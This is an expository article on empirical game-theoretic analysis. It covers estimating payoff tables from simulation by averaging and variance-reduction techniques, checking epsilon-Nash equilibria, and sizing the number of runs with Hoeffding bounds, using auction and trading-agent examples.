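# Estimating payoffs for empirical games: direct estimation, regression over strategy profiles, and epsilon-Nash checks

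## Games known only through a simulator

Empirical game-theoretic analysis studies strategic situations that a computer can simulate but nobody can write down as a formula. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, normally starts from a full description of who takes part, what each participant can do, and what each one gains under every combination of choices. Textbook auctions come with such a description, but a market where trading programs bid in dozens of auctions at once, each reacting to prices as they move, does not. A programmer can still simulate that market, run the trading programs in it and record what each one earns. The analyst then picks a few strategies, simulates combinations of them, collects the earnings in a payoff table and solves the resulting game with the ordinary tools of game theory. It is hard to know how accurate the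 solution is, because the payoffs are estimates and cover only a few of the possible strategies.

The earliest published payoff table of this kind that Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) could find, as they report in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Walsh studied agents that bid in an auction to form a supply chain. He estimated by simulation what bidding strategies earned against each other, then looked for approximate equilibria among them. In 2002 Walsh and co-authors at IBM did the same for pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and argued explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated from simulation. In *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman (2006) presented the approach under its present name, empirical game-theoretic analysis. The word "empirical" marked a contrast with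 the deductive style that prevailed in game theory at the time.

### Players, strategies and regret

A game has a set of players, and each player i has a set S_i of pure strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes what the player does in every situation that can arise. In a market game, the plan may be a program thousands of lines long that turns private information and observed prices into bids. Because the plan covers every contingency, even a game of many rounds fits into a table in which each player picks one strategy at the start. Vorobeychik, Wellman and Singh (2007), in *Learning payoff functions in infinite games*, point out that the table omits the order of moves. Solution concepts that depend on that order therefore can't be applied to the table. One example is subgame perfection, which requires sensible play at every later stage of the game.

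A strategy profile is one choice of strategy for every player. The payoff u_i(s) is what player i earns under profile s, on average over all the chance events in the game. Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy σ_i gives each pure strategy a probability, and the payoff of a mixed profile σ is the average over the pure profiles that can result, each weighted by its probability:

$$u_i(\sigma)=\sum_{s}\sigma_1(s_1)\cdots\sigma_n(s_n)\,u_i(s)$$

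A strategy's deviation payoff is the expected payoff to a player who plays it while all the others follow a given mixed strategy.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Most profiles are not equilibria, and regret measures how far they fall short. Write σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and let r stand for any pure strategy that player i could switch to. The regret of player i, and the regret of the whole profile, are

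$$\epsilon_i(\sigma)=\max_{r\in S_i}\bigl[\,u_i(r,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\,\bigr],\qquad \epsilon(\sigma)=\max_i\,\epsilon_i(\sigma)$$

The regret of a strategy profile is the most any one player could gain by switching to their best pure strategy while the others keep theirs. Checking pure strategies is enough because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, so it cannot beat the best of them. A profile with regret of at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and an exact Nash equilibrium has regret zero.

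Reeves (2005), in *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, gives two reasons for measuring a profile's regret rather than its distance from a true equilibrium. Anyone who could compute the true equilibrium would not need an approximate game, and a game may have several equilibria, in which case the distance to one of them means little. Vorobeychik and colleagues concede that a profile with small regret may be far from any exact equilibrium, but they argue that players may well be content with it if the best alternative would earn them only slightly more, particularly when their knowledge of the payoffs is noisy.

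### A two-player auction with a known answer

Testing an estimation method requires a game whose true payoffs are known. A standard choice is the first-price sealed-bid auction with two bidders. Each bidder has a private value for the item, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each submits a bid without seeing the other's, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder bids a fixed fraction s of its value, so a winner with value v gains (1 − s)v and the loser gains nothing. A bidder who raises s wins more often but gains less from each win.

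The expected payoff follows in a few lines. Let one bidder use the fraction s and the opponent the fraction t. With value v the bidder offers sv, and wins whenever the opponent's value is below sv/t. If s is smaller than t, that threshold never exceeds 1, so the chance of winning is exactly sv/t and the expected gain at value v is (1 − s)v times sv/t. The average of v² over all values is 1/3, which leaves s(1 − s)/(3t). If s is larger than t, the bidder wins for certain once v passes t/s, and one has to add up the stretch below that point and the stretch above it. The result is the formula that Vorobeychik and colleagues use, and which they credit to Reeves:

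$$u(s,t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(s-1)(t^2-3s^2)}{6s^2} & \text{if } s\ge t\\ \dfrac{s(1-s)}{3t} & \text{if } s<t\end{cases}$$

(If both fractions are zero the bids tie and each bidder expects 0.25.) For the fractions 0.5 and 0.7 the true payoffs, to three decimals, are these:

| Own fraction | Opponent uses 0.5 | Opponent uses 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.119 |
| 0.7 | 0.124 | 0.100 |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 against an opponent at 0.5 raises a bidder's chance of winning from 50% to about 64%, but the winner keeps 30% of its value instead of 50%. The move lowers the bidder's expected payoff whether the opponent is at 0.5 or 0.7, so (0.5, 0.5) is the only equilibrium of this small table. It is also an equilibrium when the bidders may use any fraction from 0 to 1, and Reeves proves that it is the only symmetric one. With n bidders, the equilibrium fraction becomes (n − 1)/n.

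At (0.7, 0.7) each bidder earns 0.100 and could earn 0.119 by dropping to 0.5, the best reply among all fractions, so the profile is a 0.019-Nash equilibrium. At (0.7, 0.5) the bidder at 0.7 could gain about 0.04 and the other nothing, and the regret of the profile is the larger of the two gains. At (0.55, 0.55) regret is only 0.0015. Near the equilibrium, a visible error in the strategy therefore lowers a bidder's payoff very little, which is convenient for giving bidders good advice but makes the equilibrium hard to locate precisely. The same method works for mixed strategies. Against an opponent who picks 0.5 or 0.7 by a fair coin toss, the deviation payoffs are 0.143 for the fraction 0.5 and 0.112 for 0.7, the averages of the two rows.

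### From the full game to an empirical game

Suppose nobody had derived the formula and the auction existed only as a simulator, a program that takes a strategy profile and returns one noisy payoff for each player. This setup involves several different games, and mixing them up causes much confusion.

The full game has all the players, every strategy that the simulator allows (here, every fraction from 0 to 1), and the true expected payoffs. A restricted game keeps the true payoffs but includes only a chosen set of strategies; the table above is the restricted game on 0.5 and 0.7. An empirical game has the same rows and columns as a restricted game, but its entries are estimates from simulation. The analyst has only the empirical game, since the true payoffs that define the other two may be unknown.

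Games with many players need a further approximation because the number of profiles grows so fast. Five players with 21 strategies each produce 53,130 different profiles even when the players are interchangeable. A player-reduced game approximates the large game using fewer players. In *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005) proposed one such reduction, in which each player of the small game controls an equal share of the players of the large one. For instance, a twelve-player auction can become a three-player game in which each player decides for four bidders.

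The analysis starts with the choice of strategies, which for trading agents is partly a craft. Reeves suggests starting from a naive strategy and adding a parameter or two. The naive strategy can perform very badly as long as the enlarged family contains something better. In the auction, for example, bidding one's full value guarantees a profit of zero, but bidding a fraction s of that value gives a family of strategies that contains the equilibrium.

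Next the analyst runs the simulator on profiles of the chosen strategies. For the profile (0.7, 0.5), one run might draw values of 0.8 and 0.3, which give bids of 0.56 and 0.15 and payoffs of 0.24 and 0. The next run might draw values of 0.6 and 0.9, which give bids of 0.42 and 0.45 and payoffs of 0 and 0.45. Neither pair of payoffs is close to the profile's true expected payoffs, 0.124 and 0.119.

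The analyst can turn the runs into a payoff table in one of two ways. Direct estimation averages the payoffs over the runs of each profile. Regression fits one payoff function to the runs of many profiles and uses it to fill in the table, including entries for profiles that the analyst never ran. Either way, the result is an ordinary game, so the analyst can use any equilibrium algorithm. A common one in this literature is replicator dynamics, which repeatedly shifts probability towards the strategies that earn more than the average.

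The solver is designed to find a solution with zero or nearly zero regret in the empirical game, so low regret there is not evidence about the true game. Checking the solution requires information that the solver did not use, such as new runs of the same profiles or runs of strategies outside the chosen set. A pure profile takes relatively few simulations to check, since only the profile itself and its one-player deviations matter. If an outside strategy earns more, the analyst adds it to the set and repeats the process. Wellman and colleagues treat this loop, in which each interim solution guides the choice of the next strategies and profiles, as the core of the method.

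### Four sources of error

The equilibrium of an empirical game can be misleading in four ways, which need different remedies. More computing time fixes only some of them.

The simulator may differ from the real world. Suppose the simulator gives bidders values between 0 and 1, while real values lie between 0.5 and 1. The general formula for this auction, which Reeves quotes from the auction literature, gives a bid halfway between one's value and 0.5, so a bidder with value 0.8 should bid 0.65. An analyst with the wrong simulator would recommend 0.40, which would never win because no rival in equilibrium bids below 0.5. The analyst can discover the mistake only from facts about real bidders, because every run of the simulator comes from the same faulty program.

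The chosen set may leave out strategies that matter. Suppose the analyst had picked only the fractions 0.7 and 0.9. Against an opponent at 0.7, the true payoff is 0.040 for bidding 0.9 and 0.100 for bidding 0.7, so (0.7, 0.7) is an equilibrium of that restricted game. In the full game its regret is 0.019, because a bidder could gain that much by switching to 0.5. Requiring bidders to bid a fixed fraction of their value is also a restriction. An opponent who bids 0.3 of its value never bids more than 0.3, and Reeves finds that the best reply among all bidding rules is to bid half one's value but never above 0.3. That reply earns 0.260, while the best fixed fraction, about 0.37, earns 0.246. Reeves also reports a result of Armantier and co-authors that as the set of allowed strategies approaches the full set, the equilibria of the restricted game approach an equilibrium of the full one. Because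 the result concerns the limit, it gives little assurance about a set of five strategies.

Noise in the runs is the most familiar of the four errors. At the profile (0.5, 0.5) each bidder loses half of all auctions, so half of its runs return exactly zero and the averages settle slowly. The payoff differences that decide an equilibrium can also be small. Against an opponent at 0.7, the payoff of 0.5 is only 0.019 higher than the payoff of 0.7. If the estimate for 0.5 is 0.010 too low and the estimate for 0.7 is 0.010 too high, the order flips, and (0.7, 0.7) appears as a second equilibrium. This is a spurious equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium of the empirical game that is not an equilibrium of the true one. More runs of the same profiles reduce this error but do not fix the other three.

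Regression fills in missing payoffs by assuming that payoffs follow some general form, and that form may be wrong. Suppose it adds one term for a bidder's own fraction and one for the opponent's, with no term that combines them. Then the best fraction is the same whatever the opponent does. In the true auction, the best fraction is about 0.37 against an opponent at 0.3 and 0.5 against an opponent at 0.5, so even unlimited data would not make the fitted function match. How much this matters depends on where the errors fall, since a function can fit payoffs poorly overall and still have an equilibrium close to the true one. Player reduction carries a similar risk without any curve-fitting, because it also computes the payoffs of many profiles from those of a few, assuming that the exact number of players who choose each strategy does not matter much.

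## Direct estimation: averaging the runs of each profile

Direct estimation treats every strategy profile as a separate measurement. The analyst runs the simulator m times on profile s, records what player i earned in each run, and enters the average in the payoff table:

$$\hat u_i(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}x_{i,k}$$

Here x with subscripts i and k is player i's payoff in run k, and the hat marks an estimate. The earliest empirical games used this method, and it is still in use. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, trained agents with several styles of play to colour a graph together, and estimated the payoffs of each combination of styles by averaging its runs.

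The sample mean is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the whole experiment. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) proves this for games that unfold as a tree of moves and chance events. If a run ends at a particular end point with probability r, then m runs are expected to end there mr times, and each visit returns that end point's true payoff on average. Summing the expected payoffs from all end points and dividing by m gives the expected payoff of the profile, even if the analyst doesn't know where any run ended.

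The argument assumes that the analyst fixes the number of runs in advance and keeps all of them, which analysts don't always do. Reeves chose where to add runs partly by looking at earlier results. He warns that anyone who keeps sampling two identical strategies until a significance test finds a difference between them will eventually get a false positive. Discarding runs carries a different risk. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, studied a simulated market from the Trading Agent Competition, an annual research tournament for trading programs. In this market, six computer manufacturers compete for parts and customers over 220 simulated days. The researchers discarded every run in which the server received nothing from some agent on six or more days. This is harmless if network faults caused the missing messages, but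 it would bias the averages if some strategy tended to crash in games it was losing.

How far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth depends on its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the payoff from run to run, σ, divided by the square root of the number of runs:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat u)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The analyst estimates σ from the same runs. With enough of them, the true payoff lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. An equilibrium depends on comparisons between payoffs, so the standard error of a difference matters more than that of a single entry. For two entries a and b from independent runs it is

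$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat u_a-\hat u_b)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m_a}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m_b}}$$

These formulas cover one entry or one comparison at a time, and a guarantee for the whole table at once needs a wider margin.

### The number of profiles

Direct estimation gives no information about a profile that nobody ran. A million runs of (0.5, 0.5) and another million of (0.7, 0.7) leave the entry for (0.5, 0.7) blank. The analyst therefore has to run every profile separately, and n players with |S| strategies each have |S|ⁿ profiles.

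When the players are interchangeable, it matters only how many of them choose each strategy. Imagine the n players in a row, with |S| − 1 dividers that separate those on the first strategy from those on the second, and so on. Each arrangement of players and dividers is one distinct profile, so the number of profiles is

$$\binom{n+|S|-1}{n}$$

For three players and three strategies this gives 10 profiles instead of 27. The saving grows with the size of the game, but so does the number of profiles that remain:

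| Game | Players | Strategies | Ordered profiles | Distinct profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three goods sold in sequence | 3 | 3 | 27 | 10 |
| Simultaneous ascending auctions | 5 | 3 | 243 | 21 |
| Supply chain market | 6 | 6 | 46,656 | 462 |
| First-price auction, four bidders | 4 | 41 | 2,825,761 | 135,751 |

Whether that many runs is feasible depends on how long each run takes. Reeves ran all 135,751 profiles of the four-bidder auction 15,000 times each, about two billion runs in total, and the method converged on the true equilibrium fraction of 3/4. This was possible because a run of that auction takes only a few arithmetic operations. For the ascending auctions, where bidders compete for several goods at once, Reeves used weeks of processor time on more than 45 million runs of each of the 21 profiles.

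A run of the supply chain market occupies seven processors for an hour. At 28 runs per profile, all 462 profiles would take about 90,000 processor-hours, or ten years on one processor. Jordan and colleagues let each strategy choice cover a pair of manufacturers, which left 56 profiles, and ran each at least 28 times. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* (Kiekintveld, 2008) reports that even after this reduction, 30 runs per profile with only five strategies took over 7,000 processor-hours.

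### A three-bidder auction in ten rows

Wellman and colleagues illustrate direct estimation with three goods sold one after another to three bidders in first-price auctions. Each bidder bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the amount the next good would add to the value of what the bidder has already won, assuming no later wins. The researchers ran each of the ten distinct profiles 10,000 times.

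An ordinary payoff table for one bidder in this game has 27 cells, three for its own choice times nine for the choices of the other two. Many cells repeat, because it makes no difference which opponent plays what. The usual way to store such a game is a heuristic payoff table, a format that Walsh and co-authors introduced in 2002. Each row is one distinct profile, and for each strategy it gives the number of players who chose it and what each of them earns:

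| Bidders at 0.3 | Payoff at 0.3 | Bidders at 0.5 | Payoff at 0.5 | Bidders at 0.7 | Payoff at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 44.7 | 1 | 44.2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 39.8 | 0 | – | 1 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 36.9 | 2 | 40.9 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 32.0 | 1 | 37.6 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 0 | – | 2 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 3 | 36.8 | 0 | – |
| 0 | – | 2 | 33.3 | 1 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 29.9 | 2 | 23.9 |
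| 0 | – | 0 | – | 3 | 22.0 |

To find what a bidder gains by switching, we move one bidder from one count column to another and compare the payoff in the new row with the original. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 44.2 (second row), and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. Both payoffs are lower than 51.5, so the profile is an equilibrium of the estimated game.

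It is also the only pure equilibrium, though the evidence for that is much weaker. When all three bid 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who switches to 0.3 earns 36.9. Wellman and colleagues rule out 0.5 by eliminating strategies in turn. First, 0.7 earns less than 0.3 whatever the others do, and once 0.7 is gone, 0.5 always earns less than 0.3. The second step depends on that gap of 0.1. Even if the 36.8 were exact, the gap would be at least two standard errors after 10,000 runs only if the payoff from switching had a standard deviation of 5 or less, which is unlikely in an auction where a bidder who wins nothing earns zero. Noise is very unlikely to overturn the equilibrium at 0.3, which has a margin of 7.3, but the true game could well have a second equilibrium at 0.5.

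### How often noise reverses a comparison

We can use the true payoffs of the two-bidder auction to calculate how often noise leads to the wrong answer. Against an opponent at 0.7, the fraction 0.5 earns only 0.019 more than 0.7, and payoffs in single runs vary far more than this. The bidder at 0.5 earns nothing in the 64% of runs it loses and half its value in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.175 per run. The standard deviation for the bidder at 0.7 is 0.112.

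Suppose the analyst makes 100 independent runs for each strategy and records this one bidder's payoff. The standard error of the difference is √(0.175²/100 + 0.112²/100), or 0.0207, slightly more than the difference itself. Under the normal approximation, the estimates come out in the wrong order about 18% of the time. When that happens, the empirical game has a spurious equilibrium at (0.7, 0.7). The chance of a wrong order falls to about 3% with 400 runs for each strategy, and to about 0.2% with 1,000.

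Each run of (0.7, 0.7) gives two payoffs for the same strategy, but this calculation uses only one. Kiekintveld averages the payoffs of all players on the same strategy within a run to reduce noise. The reduction is unusually large in this auction because exactly one bidder wins and the other gets zero, so the average has a tenth of the variance per run of a single payoff. The chance of a wrong order falls only from 18% to 14%, however, because most of the remaining noise comes from the other entry, where just one bidder uses 0.5.

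Kiekintveld also studied how noise in an estimated table affects players who rely on it. Simulated players saw noisy payoffs for randomly generated games and chose strategies by different rules. When players solved the noisy game as though it were exact, their choices got worse quickly as the noise grew. A rule based on logit equilibrium, in which opponents are more likely to choose better strategies but sometimes choose worse ones, did best across many kinds of game. An analyst who wants advice on how to play may therefore do better with a solution that allows for errors in the table than with the table's exact equilibrium.

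### Reusing the same random draws

The analyst can also reduce noise without more runs by giving the two strategies being compared the same random draws, a technique known as common random numbers. Otherwise, much of the difference between their averages comes from one strategy happening to draw better values than the other.

Take the auction again, with the opponent at 0.7. If the bidder's value is 0.8 and the opponent's is 0.3, the bidder wins with either fraction and earns 0.40 at 0.5 or 0.24 at 0.7. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the bidder at 0.5 loses to a bid of 0.35, while the bidder at 0.7 wins and earns 0.18. In many other draws the bidder loses either way and the difference is zero. The general rule for the variance of a difference is

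$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

With independent draws, the covariance is zero and the variance of the payoff difference here is 0.0430 per pair of runs. Using the same draws for both runs makes the two payoffs tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the variance to 0.0132, a factor of about 3.3. After 100 pairs, the estimates are in the wrong order about 5% of the time with the same draws, compared with 18% with independent draws.

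Reusing the draws improves comparisons but leaves each single entry as noisy as before, and an unlucky set of draws now shifts several entries together. If the same draws raised one strategy's payoff and lowered the other's, the covariance would be negative and reusing them would make the comparison worse. The gain from reusing draws also does not simply add to the gain from averaging identical players. If the analyst reuses the draws but averages both bidders at (0.7, 0.7), the variance of the difference is 0.0287, more than twice the variance with one bidder's payoff. This is because the average includes the opponent's winnings, which are high exactly when the bidder at 0.5 does badly.

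Reusing draws requires a simulator that keeps chance separate from strategy. Reeves does this by writing the simulator as a deterministic function that computes payoffs from the strategies, the players' private values and one extra random number. That number seeds a pseudorandom generator, which supplies any other chance events, such as tie-breaks.

Repeating the same random conditions across runs takes more work in a large simulator. Sodomka, Collins and Gini (2007), in *Efficient Statistical Methods for Evaluating Trading Agent Performance*, modified the server of the supply chain market, which has 37 separate random processes, so that experimenters can repeat any of them across runs. They compared the 2005 and 2006 versions of TacTex, the agent that won the tournament in both years, with 40 runs of each. The standard deviation of the profit difference was substantially smaller when both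 versions faced the same 40 sets of market conditions than when every run had fresh conditions.

They also measured how much of the noise came from the market. When the same six agents played repeatedly under identical conditions, the standard deviation of an agent's profit was between 0.8 and 1.1 million dollars. Under random conditions it was between 3.5 and 6.6 million. Market conditions therefore account for well over 90% of the variance in each agent's profit, and the agents' own random choices account for very little. Pairing removes a smaller share of the variance from a comparison between two strategies, because different strategies respond differently to the same market.

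### Correcting payoffs for luck

Sometimes the analyst cannot repeat the random draws but can observe them. The method of control variates uses these observations to adjust each payoff for good or bad luck. Let z be some measure of luck in a run, such as the value that a bidder drew, with a known average E[z]. The analyst replaces the payoff x by

$$x-\beta\,(z-E[z])$$

where β is the slope from a regression of payoffs on z. The adjustment averages zero over many runs, so the expected payoff stays the same. At (0.7, 0.7) in the two-bidder auction, the best slope on a bidder's own value is 0.3. A bidder who drew 0.8 and won 0.24 gets an adjusted payoff of 0.15, and one who drew 0.2 and lost gets 0.09. The adjustment removes 60% of the variance, and correcting for the opponent's value as well removes 75%. This share is the R² of the regression, and the number of runs needed for a given precision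 falls by the same share.

The gains are smaller in real simulators. In the four-bidder auction, Reeves found that a linear adjustment for the bidder's own value cut the variance by 41% at the equilibrium, and an exact formula for the expected payoff at each value cut it by 56%. In the competition's travel game, where agents buy flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for clients, an adjustment for client preferences and initial flight prices cut the variance by 22% over 9,000 runs. The reduction was only 9% for scores from the 2004 finals.

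In the supply chain market the main source of luck is how many computers the customers ask for. Jordan and colleagues fitted the agents' average score to the demand for low-, mid- and high-priced computers, then subtracted the effect of unusual demand from every profit:

$$\text{adjusted profit}_i=\text{profit}_i-\sum_{g}\delta_g\,(Q_g-\bar Q_g)$$

Here Q is the demand in price segment g during the run, Q̄ is its average, and δ is the regression coefficient. In the 2006 data, the coefficient for high-priced computers was 132 dollars per computer requested. If customers request 10,000 more of these computers than average in a run, the adjustment subtracts 1.32 million dollars from every agent's profit before averaging.

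Demand explained 35% of the variance in the average score of all agents in a game in the 2005 tournament, and 46% in 2006. If it explained as much within each profile, the analyst could save up to nearly half of the runs, which take seven processor-hours each. The saving would probably be smaller, because a single strategy's profit also depends on things that demand does not explain.

An error in a fitted coefficient leaves some luck in the payoffs, which reduces precision but introduces no bias. An error in the average demand shifts every payoff in the table by the same amount, because customers' demand does not depend on the agents' strategies. This shift does not affect regret, which depends only on differences between payoffs. Estimating β from the runs being adjusted does introduce a small bias, which shrinks as runs accumulate, so Reeves recommends estimating it from separate runs.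 Sodomka and colleagues object that the coefficients may become inaccurate when new strategies enter the set, and that the formula ignores variation in the supply of parts. In their comparison of the two TacTex versions, demand-adjusted profits were less noisy than raw profits but slightly noisier than paired runs. A practical advantage of the adjustment is that it works on existing runs from any server.

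### Sharing data between profiles

All these methods estimate each profile's payoffs from that profile's runs alone. Konicki and colleagues drop this restriction for simulators that report some of the events in a run as well as the payoffs. They model the game as a tree and pool runs of different profiles wherever the runs' paths through the tree overlap.

Their example is a game in which player 1 picks an action, a random event turns out A or B with a probability that depends on that action, and player 2 sees the event and responds. Suppose ten runs of one profile earn player 1 an average of 95.9. Event A occurred in six of them, with an average payoff of 97.5, and event B in the other four, with an average of 93.5. Direct estimation stops at 95.9. Now suppose the analyst also has ten runs of a second profile, in which player 1 takes the same action and player 2 follows a different strategy,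 and A occurred in five of those. Player 2 moves after the event and cannot affect its probability, so all 20 runs help to estimate it. The pooled frequency of A is 11 out of 20, or 0.55, and the new estimate for the first profile is

$$0.55\times 97.5+0.45\times 93.5=95.7$$

This estimate is also unbiased, and it depends less on how often A happened to occur in ten runs. Konicki and colleagues derive error bounds for both methods. When c profiles share the first step of a path, the bound for the tree estimate is smaller by a factor of √c, so with four such profiles it is half as large.

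They tested the method on three artificial games with 500 runs per profile, starting from 25 different random strategy sets. The tree estimates had clearly lower average error in all three games. Including a single random event in the model already made a large difference, and the error fell further as more were included. But the test conditions favoured the method. In the smallest game, payoffs ranged from 0 to 5 and the added noise had a variance of only 0.1, so most of the variation between runs came from the random event, which pooling estimates best. The gain would be smaller in a simulator where most of the variation arises after the last event in the model. Unlike direct estimation, the method also requires the analyst to know the order of moves and events.

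The tree can also supply payoffs for some profiles that nobody ran. Suppose player 1's action is fixed, and player 2 has tried one strategy that plays x after event A and y after event B, and another that plays y after A and x after B. The payoff of playing x after both events follows from the existing runs, since the first strategy covers x after A and the second covers x after B. This works only if earlier runs have reached every end point of the new profile. The payoff at a missing end point stays unknown until the analyst runs the profile or assumes something about how payoffs vary between strategies.

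## How many runs make a whole payoff table accurate

A standard error describes one entry of a payoff table, but an equilibrium depends on many entries at once. The ten-row table for the three-bidder auction has 18 payoffs. If the analyst puts a 95% confidence interval around each one and the errors are independent, the chance that all 18 intervals contain the true payoffs is 0.95^18, or about 40%. The full table for the supply chain market, with 462 profiles, has 1,512 payoffs, and on average about 76 of them would lie outside their intervals. This multiple comparisons problem is particularly awkward here because a solver selects strategies with high payoffs, so it tends to pick entries that noise has pushed up.

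The remedy is a single margin of error for the whole table. An empirical game is a uniform approximation with error ε if every payoff, for every player and every profile, lies within ε of its true value:

$$\max_{i,\,s}\,\bigl|\hat u_i(s)-u_i(s)\bigr|\le\epsilon$$

The definition covers only pure profiles, but the same margin holds for mixed ones. A mixed profile's payoff is a weighted average of entries in the table, so its error is a weighted average of the entries' errors and cannot exceed the largest.

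### What a uniform approximation guarantees

Karl Tuyls and co-authors, in work first circulated in 2018 and published in 2020, showed that every equilibrium of the true game is at least an approximate equilibrium of a uniform approximation. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, proved a result that covers both directions. Write Γ for the true game, Γ̂ for the empirical game, and E with a subscript for the set of profiles whose regret is at most that number. If every payoff is within ε, then

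$$E_0(\Gamma)\subseteq E_{2\epsilon}(\hat\Gamma)\subseteq E_{4\epsilon}(\Gamma)$$

An analyst who lists all the 2ε-Nash equilibria of the empirical game will find every exact equilibrium of the true game, and every profile on the list will be a 4ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game.

The proof needs only subtraction. Take any profile σ, any player i, and any strategy r to which the player could switch. Let g be the player's true gain from switching, and ĝ the gain according to the empirical game. Then

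$$\hat g-g=\bigl[\hat u_i(r,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(r,\sigma_{-i})\bigr]-\bigl[\hat u_i(\sigma)-u_i(\sigma)\bigr]$$

Each bracket is the error in one payoff and lies between −ε and ε, so the two gains differ by at most 2ε. This holds for every player and strategy, so the largest gain, which is the profile's regret, also differs by at most 2ε between the empirical game and the true game.

If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, a profile's regret in the empirical game is within 2ε of its true regret. A true equilibrium therefore has an empirical regret of at most 2ε, and a profile with an empirical regret of 2ε has a true regret of at most 4ε. An exact equilibrium of the empirical game, which is what most solvers return, has a true regret of at most 2ε. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues,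 2022) extends the argument to other quantities that change by at most a fixed multiple of the payoff error. For example, the average payoff of all players at a given profile is within ε of its true value.

The 2ε and 4ε bounds are both tight. In the two-bidder auction, bidding the fraction 0.5 against an opponent at 0.7 earns 0.019 more than bidding 0.7. If ε is half that gap, opposite errors of size ε can make the two estimates tie, and (0.7, 0.7) then becomes an exact equilibrium of the empirical game with a true regret of 2ε. At (0.7, 0.5), the bidder at 0.7 could gain 0.042 by switching. If ε is 0.0105, errors can shrink the apparent gain to 0.021, or 2ε, so the profile gets onto the analyst's list although its true regret is 4ε.

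A search for equilibria needs the tolerance even when there are very many runs. *Probabilistic analysis of simulation-based games* (Vorobeychik, 2010) shows that the equilibria of the empirical game coincide with those of the true game in the limit, as the number of runs grows without bound, but with any finite number an exact search can still miss an equilibrium. Suppose that the bidders may use only the fractions 0.4 and 0.6. Against an opponent at 0.6, both fractions earn exactly 0.133, so (0.6, 0.6) is an equilibrium. The two estimates will almost never tie, and about half the time 0.4 will come out ahead. The profile (0.6, 0.6) is then not an exact equilibrium of the empirical game, whether the analyst made a thousand runs or a billion. Its empirical regret is tiny, though, so a search that allows for 2ε still finds it.

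The theorem doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the worst equilibrium's payoffs. In the same example, the game's other pure equilibrium, (0.4, 0.4), pays each bidder 0.2. If noise removes the equilibrium at (0.6, 0.6), the worst equilibrium of the empirical game pays about 0.2 each, while the worst equilibrium of the true game pays 0.133, and a smaller ε doesn't close the gap. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues make the general point that uniform approximations do not give reliable estimates of the worst equilibrium's welfare, or of the price of anarchy, which compares that welfare with the best achievable. The theorem also covers only the restricted game, not the strategies the analyst left out.

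### The number of runs from Hoeffding's inequality

To bring every payoff within ε, Tuyls and co-authors relied on Hoeffding's inequality. This bound on the error of an average requires only the range c of the payoffs, which is the distance between the lowest and the highest payoff that a run can return. For the average of m independent runs,

$$P\bigl(|\hat u-u|\ge\epsilon\bigr)\le 2\,e^{-2m\epsilon^2/c^2}$$

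Let K be the number of payoffs in the table, and δ the risk that the analyst accepts of one or more payoffs being off by more than ε. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. It is therefore enough to hold the risk for each payoff to δ/K, a step known as the Bonferroni correction. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/K and solving for m gives

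$$m=\frac{c^2\,\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

In the auction table for the fractions 0.5 and 0.7, a run pays between 0 and 0.5, so c is 0.5, and K is 4. An error of 0.0095 is just under half of the smallest gap between the two strategies. If every payoff is at least that accurate, 0.5 beats 0.7 against both opponents in the empirical game too, and (0.5, 0.5) is its only equilibrium. For 95% confidence the formula gives

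$$m=\frac{0.25\times\ln(160)}{2\times 0.0095^2}\approx 7{,}030$$

runs per profile, or about 21,000 for the three distinct profiles.

Tuyls and co-authors used Šidák's slightly different correction, which assumes that the errors of different payoffs are independent. In the auction it would save 27 runs per profile. The assumption is hard to justify because payoffs from the same run are usually related. In this auction, for example, when one bidder wins, the other loses. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues describe a game whose payoffs all rise on snowy days and fall on rainy ones. The Bonferroni correction stays valid however the payoffs are related, as long as each run of a profile draws the weather afresh, so the analyst can also reuse the same random draws across profiles.

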